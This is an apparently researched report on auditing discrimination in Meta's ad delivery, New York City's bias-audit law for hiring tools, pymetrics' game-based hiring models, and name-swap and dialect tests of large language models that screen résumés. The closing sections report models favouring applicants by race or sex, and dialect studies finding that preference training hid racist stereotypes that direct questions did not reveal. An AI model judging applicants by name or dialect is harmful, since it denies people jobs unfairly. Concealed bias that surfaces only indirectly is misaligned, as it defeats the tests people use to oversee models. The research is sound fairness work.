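The settlement counts impressions instead of people. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the ad has equal delivery ratios for men and women. Its variance is zero if the eligible ratios are also equal. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

Coverage also counts every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million, so Meta could meet its targets while leaving its largest campaigns uncorrected. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers used 32,867 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. Under the target for race, 19% of ads can exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions in the sample.

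There is no evidence that Meta did this. In Guidehouse's fifth report, coverage for race at the 10% limit was 83.8% among all ads with at least 300 impressions and 85.5% among those with more than 1,000, so the smallest ads met the limit less often. That fits Meta's statement that the system works less well for low-volume ads. The figures do not rule out a problem among the very largest ads, and Imana and colleagues suggest that the reviewer check coverage separately by size.

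*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for the advocacy group Upturn that draws on the same research, adds that the VRS covers only race and gender. The VRS does not address disability or national origin, which the Fair Housing Act also protects, or groups defined by a combination of traits, such as Black women.

Meta judges the system by the targets it agreed with the government. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), the company's vice president for civil rights, wrote that the VRS would make an ad's actual audience more like its eligible audience. Later updates to the post reported that the reviewer had verified compliance. On that measure, the outside test supports Meta for housing ads. Meta also describes the system as an early step and lists the choice of baseline among the open questions.

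### After court supervision

When the targets were settled, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced that the supervision would end on 27 June 2026. As of November 2025, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* showed no filing after January 2023, and neither side appears to have announced an extension since. If the agreement expired on schedule, it no longer obliges Meta to run the VRS, meet the targets or pay a reviewer.

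Public reporting seems to have stopped much earlier. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last of which covers May to August 2024. The department's separate page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, dates from the same month as that update. The settlement called for about five more reviews before it ended. In a December 2023 announcement, Meta promised to post the reports on its own site as they came out, but by July 2026 it had added nothing to that announcement.

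It is unclear whether the VRS is still running. In August 2026, Meta's description of it was still online, and a Meta help page recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, still treated housing ads as a special category. Advertisers switch on the VRS by declaring that category, but Meta would need the category even without the VRS, for the targeting limits it adopted in 2019. Repeating the 36-pair test would give a better answer and, at $20 an ad, would cost only $1,440 in advertising.

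As the federal government retreats from disparate-impact enforcement, private groups have turned to local law. The Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights organisation, is suing Meta in Washington, D.C., over education ads, which the VRS has never covered. It alleges that Meta shows ads for-profit colleges have placed disproportionately to Black users. In July 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case, according to the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *D.C. Court Allows ERC’s Lawsuit Against Meta Over Algorithmic Bias to Proceed* (2025). Under the ruling, the alleged conduct would be unlawful, but the Equal Rights Center still has to prove that it happened.

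## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use certain hiring software to screen people to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. The law relies on this disclosure and, unlike Meta's settlement, does not limit how large a disparity can be. When enforcement began in July 2023, the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

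### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use statistics or machine learning to produce a score, ranking or recommendation about a job applicant or a candidate for promotion. It does not cover software that looks for potential recruits who have not applied, or scoring formulas whose inputs and weights a recruiter chose by hand.

The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023, a tool does this only if the employer

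- relies on its output alone,
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses its output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring software, which scores applicants the same way at both. One employer weights the score at 40%, and experience and an interview at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other weights the score at 30% and the other two criteria at 35% each, so it does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

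Some people predicted this problem while the department was writing the rules. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 46 public comments on the final draft. Civil-society groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and the department kept it.

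### What the auditor measures

An auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and compares those rates in the same way. The audit must cover sex, race and combinations of the two, so it can reveal a disparity against Black women that the federal Guidelines do not require anyone to look for. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

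The median is a poor stand-in for the thresholds employers use. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. But if the top 20 scorers are 15 men and 5 women, an employer that interviews only those 20 has an impact ratio of 0.33.

The audit should normally use records of real applicants, but the auditor may use test data if there are too few. The records can come from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records, but the rules set no minimum share, so pooling can hide a disparity at one employer, just as pooling across jobs can hide a disparity in one job.

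### Notices, fines and bad results

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the impact ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The employer can give this notice in a general statement on its careers page.

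The notice must explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation. The rules do not require an employer to offer an alternative, although disability law may. Some summaries, including DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), overstate this provision by calling it a right to opt out.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to give notice.

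The city does not fine employers for a bad audit result or require them to fix or withdraw the tool. Its rules include a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. A real employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool.

Other discrimination laws still apply, and a published ratio of 0.33 would be useful evidence for a rejected applicant who wanted to sue. This gives employers a reason to withhold bad results. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the audit law at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost far more.

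### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students searched as job applicants would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

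These numbers look very low, but the researchers could not calculate how many employers were breaking the law because they did not know how many used a covered tool. They call this "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The table adds whether each would break the city's rules.

| Possible reason | Breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
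| It does not know about the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It notifies applicants by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the posting must be "clear and conspicuous" |

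Wright and colleagues also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

There is some evidence that employers withhold bad results. Several audit providers said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not respond when they asked about it, and may have stopped using the tool in the city.

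In the 13 distinct reports the researchers analysed, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate that rule. If they are right, the published audits underrepresent the tools that violate it.

### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of these audits and covers July 2023 to early November 2024. The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

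At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the nine low ratios out of 386, because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. A full audit has two ratios for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two, or 23 in total. If about 2% of all ratios were low and these were scattered at random, roughly 40% of full audits would contain at least one.

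All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern. Some low ratios may be due to chance, since the rules do not require a significance test and compare every group with the one that has the highest rate. If that group is small, its rate can be high by luck, which lowers every other group's ratio.

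Auditors can also make a tool look fairer than it is by using the wrong group as the benchmark. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if every group is compared with the one that has the highest selection rate. Suppose the highest rate is 60%, but the auditor uses a group with a rate of 50% as the benchmark. A group with a rate of 45% then gets a ratio of 0.90 instead of 0.75 and appears to pass.

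The source of the data is often a problem too. Three quarters of the reports used real applicants' records, 16% used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which the rest used. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function instead of the tool, so that audit could not detect bias in the tool.

Pooling data across employers made even the audits with real data hard to interpret. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, and these reports seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rules allow employers to share an audit, but an applicant to one of these companies could not tell how much of the data came from that company. In 62% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify which job the employer used the tool for.

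### Missing race and sex data

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the ratios leave those people out. Several audits had more applicants with missing data than with known data. *Towards Using AI Bias Audits As Inputs For Red Teaming and Performance* (Ogbanufe, 2026) reports that the missing share ranged from under 3% to over 50%.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far applicants with missing demographic data could change each ratio. Suppose a tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the highest group's rate is 50%, so the published ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all 50 belonged to this group and the tool rejected them all, the group's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and its ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected all 50, the rate would be 95 out of 150 and the ratio about 1.27.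 The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.60 to about 1.27.

In the audits that gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants whose race was unknown belonged to one group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still high enough to make a published ratio of 0.8 or more unreliable in many cases. Auditors could narrow the range of possible ratios by reporting how often the tool selected applicants whose race was unknown, but the law does not require this.

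The audits also cannot show whether disparities are falling. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 counterparts for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones, and others mixed old and new data. Without version numbers, readers often could not tell whether the vendor had changed the tool. Some employers or auditors had also erased the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

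### How auditors describe the work

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023. Most approved of the law's aims but thought it did not work well. One called it "the first pancake", which is always bad but has to come before the good ones.

Auditors struggled to get data because the law applies to employers, while vendors often hold the records. Some vendors refused to release them or cited confidentiality agreements. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the researchers say the city's rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women, because half of the US population is.

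The rules also leave room for manipulation. One auditor said a dishonest colleague could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees disagreed about independence. Some thought an auditor should never advise a client on how to fix problems, while others said working closely with clients gave them better data. In some early cases, another department of the same company did the audit, even though the rules bar a company's employees from acting as its auditor.

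Interviewees also described benefits. One said clients first denied a bad result, insisting they must have sent the wrong data, but eventually accepted it. Others used the audit to persuade companies to document their AI systems and train their staff. These accounts come from people who sell such services, and none includes a measured reduction in a disparity.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how the department enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

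The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), puts the total at two in two years. One reason may be that people could not get through. When state auditors posed as complainants and called 311, the city's information line, only 3 of 12 calls reached the right place. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits under the law.

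Even with a working phone line, applicants who never saw a notice would have had no way of knowing whether software scored them or how much weight the employer gave the score.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality, independence, data, methods and public posting of the bias audits. These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several. The department had chosen the 32 companies from lists of employers that had published an audit, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it checked only companies that had made some effort to comply.

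The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because it had limited resources. The lack of evidence means little, since the department had barely looked for violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better staff training, closer review of audits, and checks on whether employers renew them each year. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to follow up all 17 potential violations, though it said it might review some.

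Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it.

### What changed in 2026

*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased the department's budget and staff in 2026, and that it now has a research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. In October, he presented an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

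Analysts could help the department find employers that use covered tools without posting an audit, since its complaint system has failed to find them. But the added capacity has not yet led to any publicly reported fine under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and none appears to have been made public by November 2026. It is unclear how many of its promises to the Comptroller the department has kept.

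### An audit market and a public record

Supporters can fairly argue that the law prompted new auditing. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing firms and tools from 22 vendors. Wright and colleagues criticise the law heavily but think it is making some early progress by getting employers to measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

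The public record has also been useful, despite its gaps. The state used researchers' lists of published audits to test the city's enforcement on a set of companies, and the audits showed which rules future laws would need to tighten. Both groups of researchers recommend a central public repository, which would make audits easier to find and, if it kept old versions, harder to remove. Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio and defining covered tools by what they do, so that an employer could not escape the law by changing the weight it gives a score.

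The market for these audits is a weaker achievement. Some of the auditors interviewed earned more from helping companies prepare for audits and giving general advice on AI than from the audits. Auditors that depend on repeat business from employers have little reason to be strict when no regulator checks their work. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that passed tools even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

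The law was also supposed to work through pressure from applicants and regulators. Applicants can rarely use the audits, since even trained students often failed to find them in half an hour. The audits also include no comparable figures for human recruiters, so an applicant cannot tell whether the tool or a recruiter would be fairer. Federal regulators could have acted on bad ratios, but the EEOC now plans to rescind the Guidelines.

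No published study appears to have measured whether the law changed who gets hired. The audits cannot show this because they contain no figures from before the law and cover only employers that chose to publish. A study would need hiring records from before and after July 2023, including from employers that never posted an audit. A 2026 City Council measure, listed on the legislation tracker intro.nyc, would require a study of how automated tools affect hiring, but only for the city's own workforce.

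## Hiring models that pymetrics had already adjusted for fairness

New York's published audits rarely show how a hiring tool treated the applicants for a particular job. Bommasani and colleagues could examine this at pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games, because the company gave them four years of records. The company said it tested its models for disparities before release and did not deploy any that failed. It had also paid outside researchers to check that procedure.

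### How the company built and adjusted a model

Pymetrics built custom models for employers. Each employer chose at least 50 people who already did the job well, and they played games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. Pymetrics used these employees as positive examples, drew earlier players from its database to represent the likely applicants, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the standard setup, the company recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

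This design can carry an imbalance in an employer's workforce into the model. If most of the chosen employees are white men, and white men tend to play one of the games differently, the classifier may give higher scores to people who play that way, even though it never receives anyone's race or sex.

To prevent this, pymetrics tested its models on a separate set of players, which it called the bias group. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that this group typically contained more than 10,000 people who had reported their race and sex, with equal proportions from each demographic group. The company's software tried many combinations of the 64 measurements from the games to find a model that predicted well and treated the demographic groups similarly. Suppose a reaction-time measurement helps identify good employees, but white players do better on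 it than Black players. Dropping that measurement might raise the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 but make the model slightly less accurate.

A model had to pass the four-fifths rule at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores, the usual cut-offs for "recommended" and "highly recommended". If no model passed, pymetrics staff could ask the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples. Frida Polli, the company's chief executive, told Fortune (2019) that the rule should be a "minimum standard for avoiding bias".

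### The audit that pymetrics paid for

Polli also said the company was arranging an outside audit, which a team from Northeastern University carried out in summer 2020. The company funded the audit through a research grant to the university, paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. The lead auditor also promised not to work for a competitor, according to *Algorithm Audits*, the team's page about the contract.

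The auditors read the source code and the records of seven completed models, along with the data for one of them. They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and did not train models on race or sex. They also tried to trick the system into approving a biased model, for example by supplying a set of exemplary employees who were mostly white men. The software either found a model that passed anyway, or found none and the process stopped.

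An employee could still have skipped the test and released a biased model, because the software did not block it. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

Black players had more missing game results than other groups, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median for all players. The auditors also tried six other methods and found that the choice made little difference to whether the model passed. That model met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, so an employer that wanted only the top tenth of applicants could not have relied on the result.

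Wilson, Mislove and colleagues reported to the company in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that pymetrics had passed their audit, subject to the limits of what they had examined. They had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and sex. They did not study whether the games predicted job performance, or check the company's claim that it retested models every year on real applicants and replaced those that failed.

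Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judged the audit much more thorough than one commissioned by HireVue, but noted that the audit did not disclose specific bias statistics for finished models. Four pymetrics employees, including Polli, co-authored the academic paper on the audit, which auditors would normally write alone. The auditors said that the company had not altered their methods or results.

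### The company's own results

The company's analysis of real applicants was also favourable. The 60 models it covered were built for 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020 and had scored about 400,000 candidates. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates and 0.97 for Hispanic candidates, both compared with white candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. The analysis did not include a ratio for Asian candidates.

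Individual models may have failed despite these averages. The ratios for Black candidates varied around their average with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, roughly one in ten would have been below 0.8, although some of the variation would have been due to chance.

### Position by position

Bommasani and colleagues studied 4,197,168 applications submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio was therefore 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

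The researchers then tested each position separately for adverse impact. The table shows the results before and after correcting for the number of tests. The last column uses the corrected results.

| Group | Recommended overall | Positions tested | Adverse impact | After correction | Group's applications to affected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
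| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction, known as Benjamini–Hochberg, aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it flags. It ranks the tests by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With 772 tests, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 772 for the smallest p-value, twice that for the second smallest, and so on. The correction removed nearly all the findings for Hispanic applicants but left more than half of those for Black and Asian applicants. The uncorrected figures still matter to an individual employer, because a regulator may investigate a single job without considering hundreds of others.

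Affected positions account for a much larger share of Black applicants' applications than of all positions, partly because a real disparity is easier to detect in a position with many applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have received a recommendation.

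Differences between men and women were much rarer. Only 17 positions had adverse impact against women and one against men. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, a group that the 2020 auditors had agreed not to test.

Pooling positions hid most of these disparities, as in the invented example of two jobs. Even when the researchers grouped positions by broad occupation, only architecture and engineering had a ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black and 0.79 for Asian applicants. New York's audit rules allow this pooling, but the company's written procedure called for a separate analysis of each position and location.

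### Why an adjusted model can fail on real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company had developed its models, so they measured the failures without explaining them. The 2020 auditors had already identified a likely cause. The bias group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. This group consisted of past players who had chosen to answer questions about their race and sex. The company matched them to a new client's applicants by language, device and sometimes region.

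Suppose a model for a trading job recommends 50% of white players and 45% of Black players in the bias group, a ratio of 0.90. Suppose also that many white applicants already work in finance and play the games much as the bank's traders do, so the model recommends 65% of white applicants. If it recommends 48% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.74. The position now fails, even though the model has not changed and it recommends a larger share of both white and Black people than it did in the bias group.

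The overall recommendation rate suggests that applicants did differ from the test population. The company described its cut-off as the 50th percentile, so about half of a similar population should have passed, but the models recommended 58.2% of applicants on average.

Reusing models would make such mismatches more common. The records contain 555 models for 1,746 positions, or about three positions per model, and 42 of the models served more than one employer. A model that passed its test once could then screen several quite different sets of applicants.

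Searching for a model that passes can also inflate that model's test result. With about 2,000 people from each racial group, an impact ratio near 0.8 has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way. If the software tries many models on the same people, some will pass partly by luck. This could explain a drop from 0.82 in the test to 0.78 in use, but not a much larger one.

Some clients also asked for changes to the fairness test, which could include replacing the four-fifths rule with another standard. The auditors said their verdict did not apply to those customised models. It is unclear how many of the affected positions used a customised model.

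Annual retesting on real applicants was supposed to catch these failures. Neither group of researchers checked how well it worked, and even a prompt retest would come too late for the people a model had already rejected. The agreement under which pymetrics shared its records let the company start fixing any problems before publication and have that work described in the paper, but the paper describes no such work.

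### What the records cannot show

Race was not recorded for about 60% of applicants, so the researchers could test only about half of the 1,746 positions for any one group. They expect their figures to understate the number of people affected. Adverse impact could be more or less common among the positions they could not test.

The records also contain no unadjusted models, so they show that adjustment did not prevent adverse impact, but not whether it reduced it. The nearest comparison with ordinary hiring is an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That experiment measured callbacks for similar résumés, and some of the companies may have used screening software, so the figures do not show whether pymetrics was fairer than human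 recruiters.

The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. The one model that the 2020 auditors examined with its data was 72% accurate at telling the client's employees from other players, but applicants who resemble current staff may not perform well. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, recommends that employers advance a small random sample of the people their software would reject and see how they perform, according to HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

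The study did not follow applicants to interviews or job offers, so the number who lost a job because of a disparity is unknown. The records end in 2022, when pymetrics was sold, and may not describe the models its new owner uses. The results also may not apply to other kinds of screening, such as software that reads résumés.

### Rejection from every position

An applicant whom one pymetrics model rejected was also more likely to be rejected at other employers that used pymetrics. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20, were not recommended for any of them. Of the much larger number who applied to four, 10% were not recommended for any.

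Bommasani and colleagues estimated how many applicants would be rejected from every position by chance. They assumed that decisions for different positions were independent and multiplied the positions' rejection rates. If every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to four would be rejected from all of them (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03), as would about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten.

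Some of the excess is unsurprising. The company reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor session could affect many applications. An applicant who doesn't closely resemble successful employees in one job may also be a weak match for similar jobs.

The same calculation accurately predicted repeated rejection in the experiment with fictitious applications. The researchers take this as a sign that the excess at pymetrics may come from employers sharing a vendor. But the experiment's designers had made the résumés about equally appealing, which removed many of the differences that would cause the same person to fail repeatedly. The comparison therefore cannot separate the vendor's effect from differences between real applicants.

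The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 models and found that every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 of them. But applicants don't know which models would recommend them. In a simulation that limited people to positions related to those they had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

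Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question how much harm this does. If the number of jobs and applicants is fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. When one employer hires the top-ranked candidate, the next can hire the runner-up. Sharing an algorithm may change who is left out, but it does not necessarily make it more likely that a whole racial group is excluded. They find it a stronger objection that one algorithm lacks the information that several different ones could provide together.

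## Language models that judge job applicants, measured across model generations

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can read a résumé without special training, unlike the custom models at pymetrics. An employer gives it the résumé and a job description and asks for a score, a yes or no, or a suggested salary. Outside researchers can do the same, so they have tested these models much more often than commercial hiring products. But nearly all the evidence comes from invented applications, and the group the models favour has changed over time.

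### The name-swap test

The usual test copies an older experiment on human employers. A researcher gives a résumé a name that Americans associate with a particular race or sex, and asks the model to judge the résumé. The researcher then changes only the name and asks again. The qualifications are identical, so a consistent difference in the model's judgments over many résumés must come from the name, although a name can suggest social class as well as race or sex.

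Suppose a model judges 1,000 résumés, once each with a typically white name and once with a typically Black name. For 950 of them, both versions get the same answer. For 35, the model advances only the version with the white name, and for 15 only the version with the Black name. The gap is (35 − 15) ÷ 1,000, or 2 percentage points in favour of white names. McNemar's test, which suits paired data like these, checks for chance using only the 50 pairs with different answers:

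χ² = (|35 − 15| − 1)² ÷ (35 + 15) = 7.2

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this gap is significant.

A gap of two percentage points can pass or fail the four-fifths rule, depending on how selective the employer is. If the model advances 60% of white-named and 58% of Black-named résumés, the impact ratio is 0.97. If it advances 6% and 4%, the ratio is 0.67.

Names can affect a model's answers even when the gap is zero. If the 50 pairs had split evenly, the gap would have disappeared, but up to 50 applicants would still have got a different answer because of their name. Some of those differences could be noise, since a model may answer the same request differently the second time.

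### White names ahead in 2024

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models. These models turn each text into a list of numbers instead of writing an answer. Texts with similar content get similar numbers, so a recruiter can rank résumés by how close their numbers are to the job description's. Wilson and Caliskan combined 554 résumés with 120 first names and checked which groups' résumés came closest to 571 job descriptions in nine occupations.

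*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) reports 27 comparisons, covering three models and nine occupations. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of them. Female names had a significant advantage in 11.1%, while male names were ahead in 51.9%. White men were ahead of Black men in all 27.

The 85% figure that news reports often quote is the share of comparisons that favored white names, not the size of their advantage. It also depends on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan matched names by how common they are in written text, and found that matching them differently could change whether most comparisons favored white or Black names.

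Tests of chatbots from the same period gave less consistent results. Wilson and Caliskan cite a Bloomberg investigation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the disadvantaged group varied by occupation. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarises another 2024 test, in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one of three industries.

### Dialect instead of names

A model can also infer race from the way someone writes. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the writer without mentioning race. One pair of texts began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers then asked the same models directly about African Americans.

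GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans were all positive when the models were asked directly, but their strongest associations with African American English were all negative. Across the 12 models, the stereotypes linked to the dialect most resembled those that Americans expressed in surveys from the 1930s. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard instead of professor or economist. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that the models were not simply penalising non-standard writing.

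Only two models in the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had gone through human feedback training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the answers they prefer. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that this training had hidden the stereotypes without removing them. If so, a model could pass a name-swap test and still penalise applicants for their dialect.

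Few people write résumés in African American English, so the finding matters more for chat interviews and transcripts of spoken ones. It also comes from models several generations old, and the main hiring studies of 2026 have tested names and other résumé details instead of dialect.

### How the direction changed

By 2025, several chatbots showed almost no gap in simple name-swap tests when the prompt told them not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and careers-page text. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes one of the models they tested.

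The added details produced large gaps in favour of Black candidates. For Mistral Small, a model that anyone can download, the gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when given a description of Meta as the employer. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it.

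Deleting applicants' names would not have removed the bias, because the models also favoured anonymous applicants who listed an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, over those who listed one from Georgetown or Emory.

These results seem to contradict Wilson and Caliskan's, but the two studies used different kinds of models, tasks and prompts. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 chatbots the same test, so only the model varied. Each chatbot gave a yes or no on invented applicants to about 6,000 real job postings, with 24,024 pairs of Black and white names. The table shows five of the models.

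| Model | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12, favours white names | 1.92, favours men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favours Black names | 2.12, favours women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67, favours Black names | 0.18, favours women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37, favours Black names | 0.03, not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 0.14, not significant | 0.11, not significant |

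None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points. OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024, and showed no clear difference in 2026.

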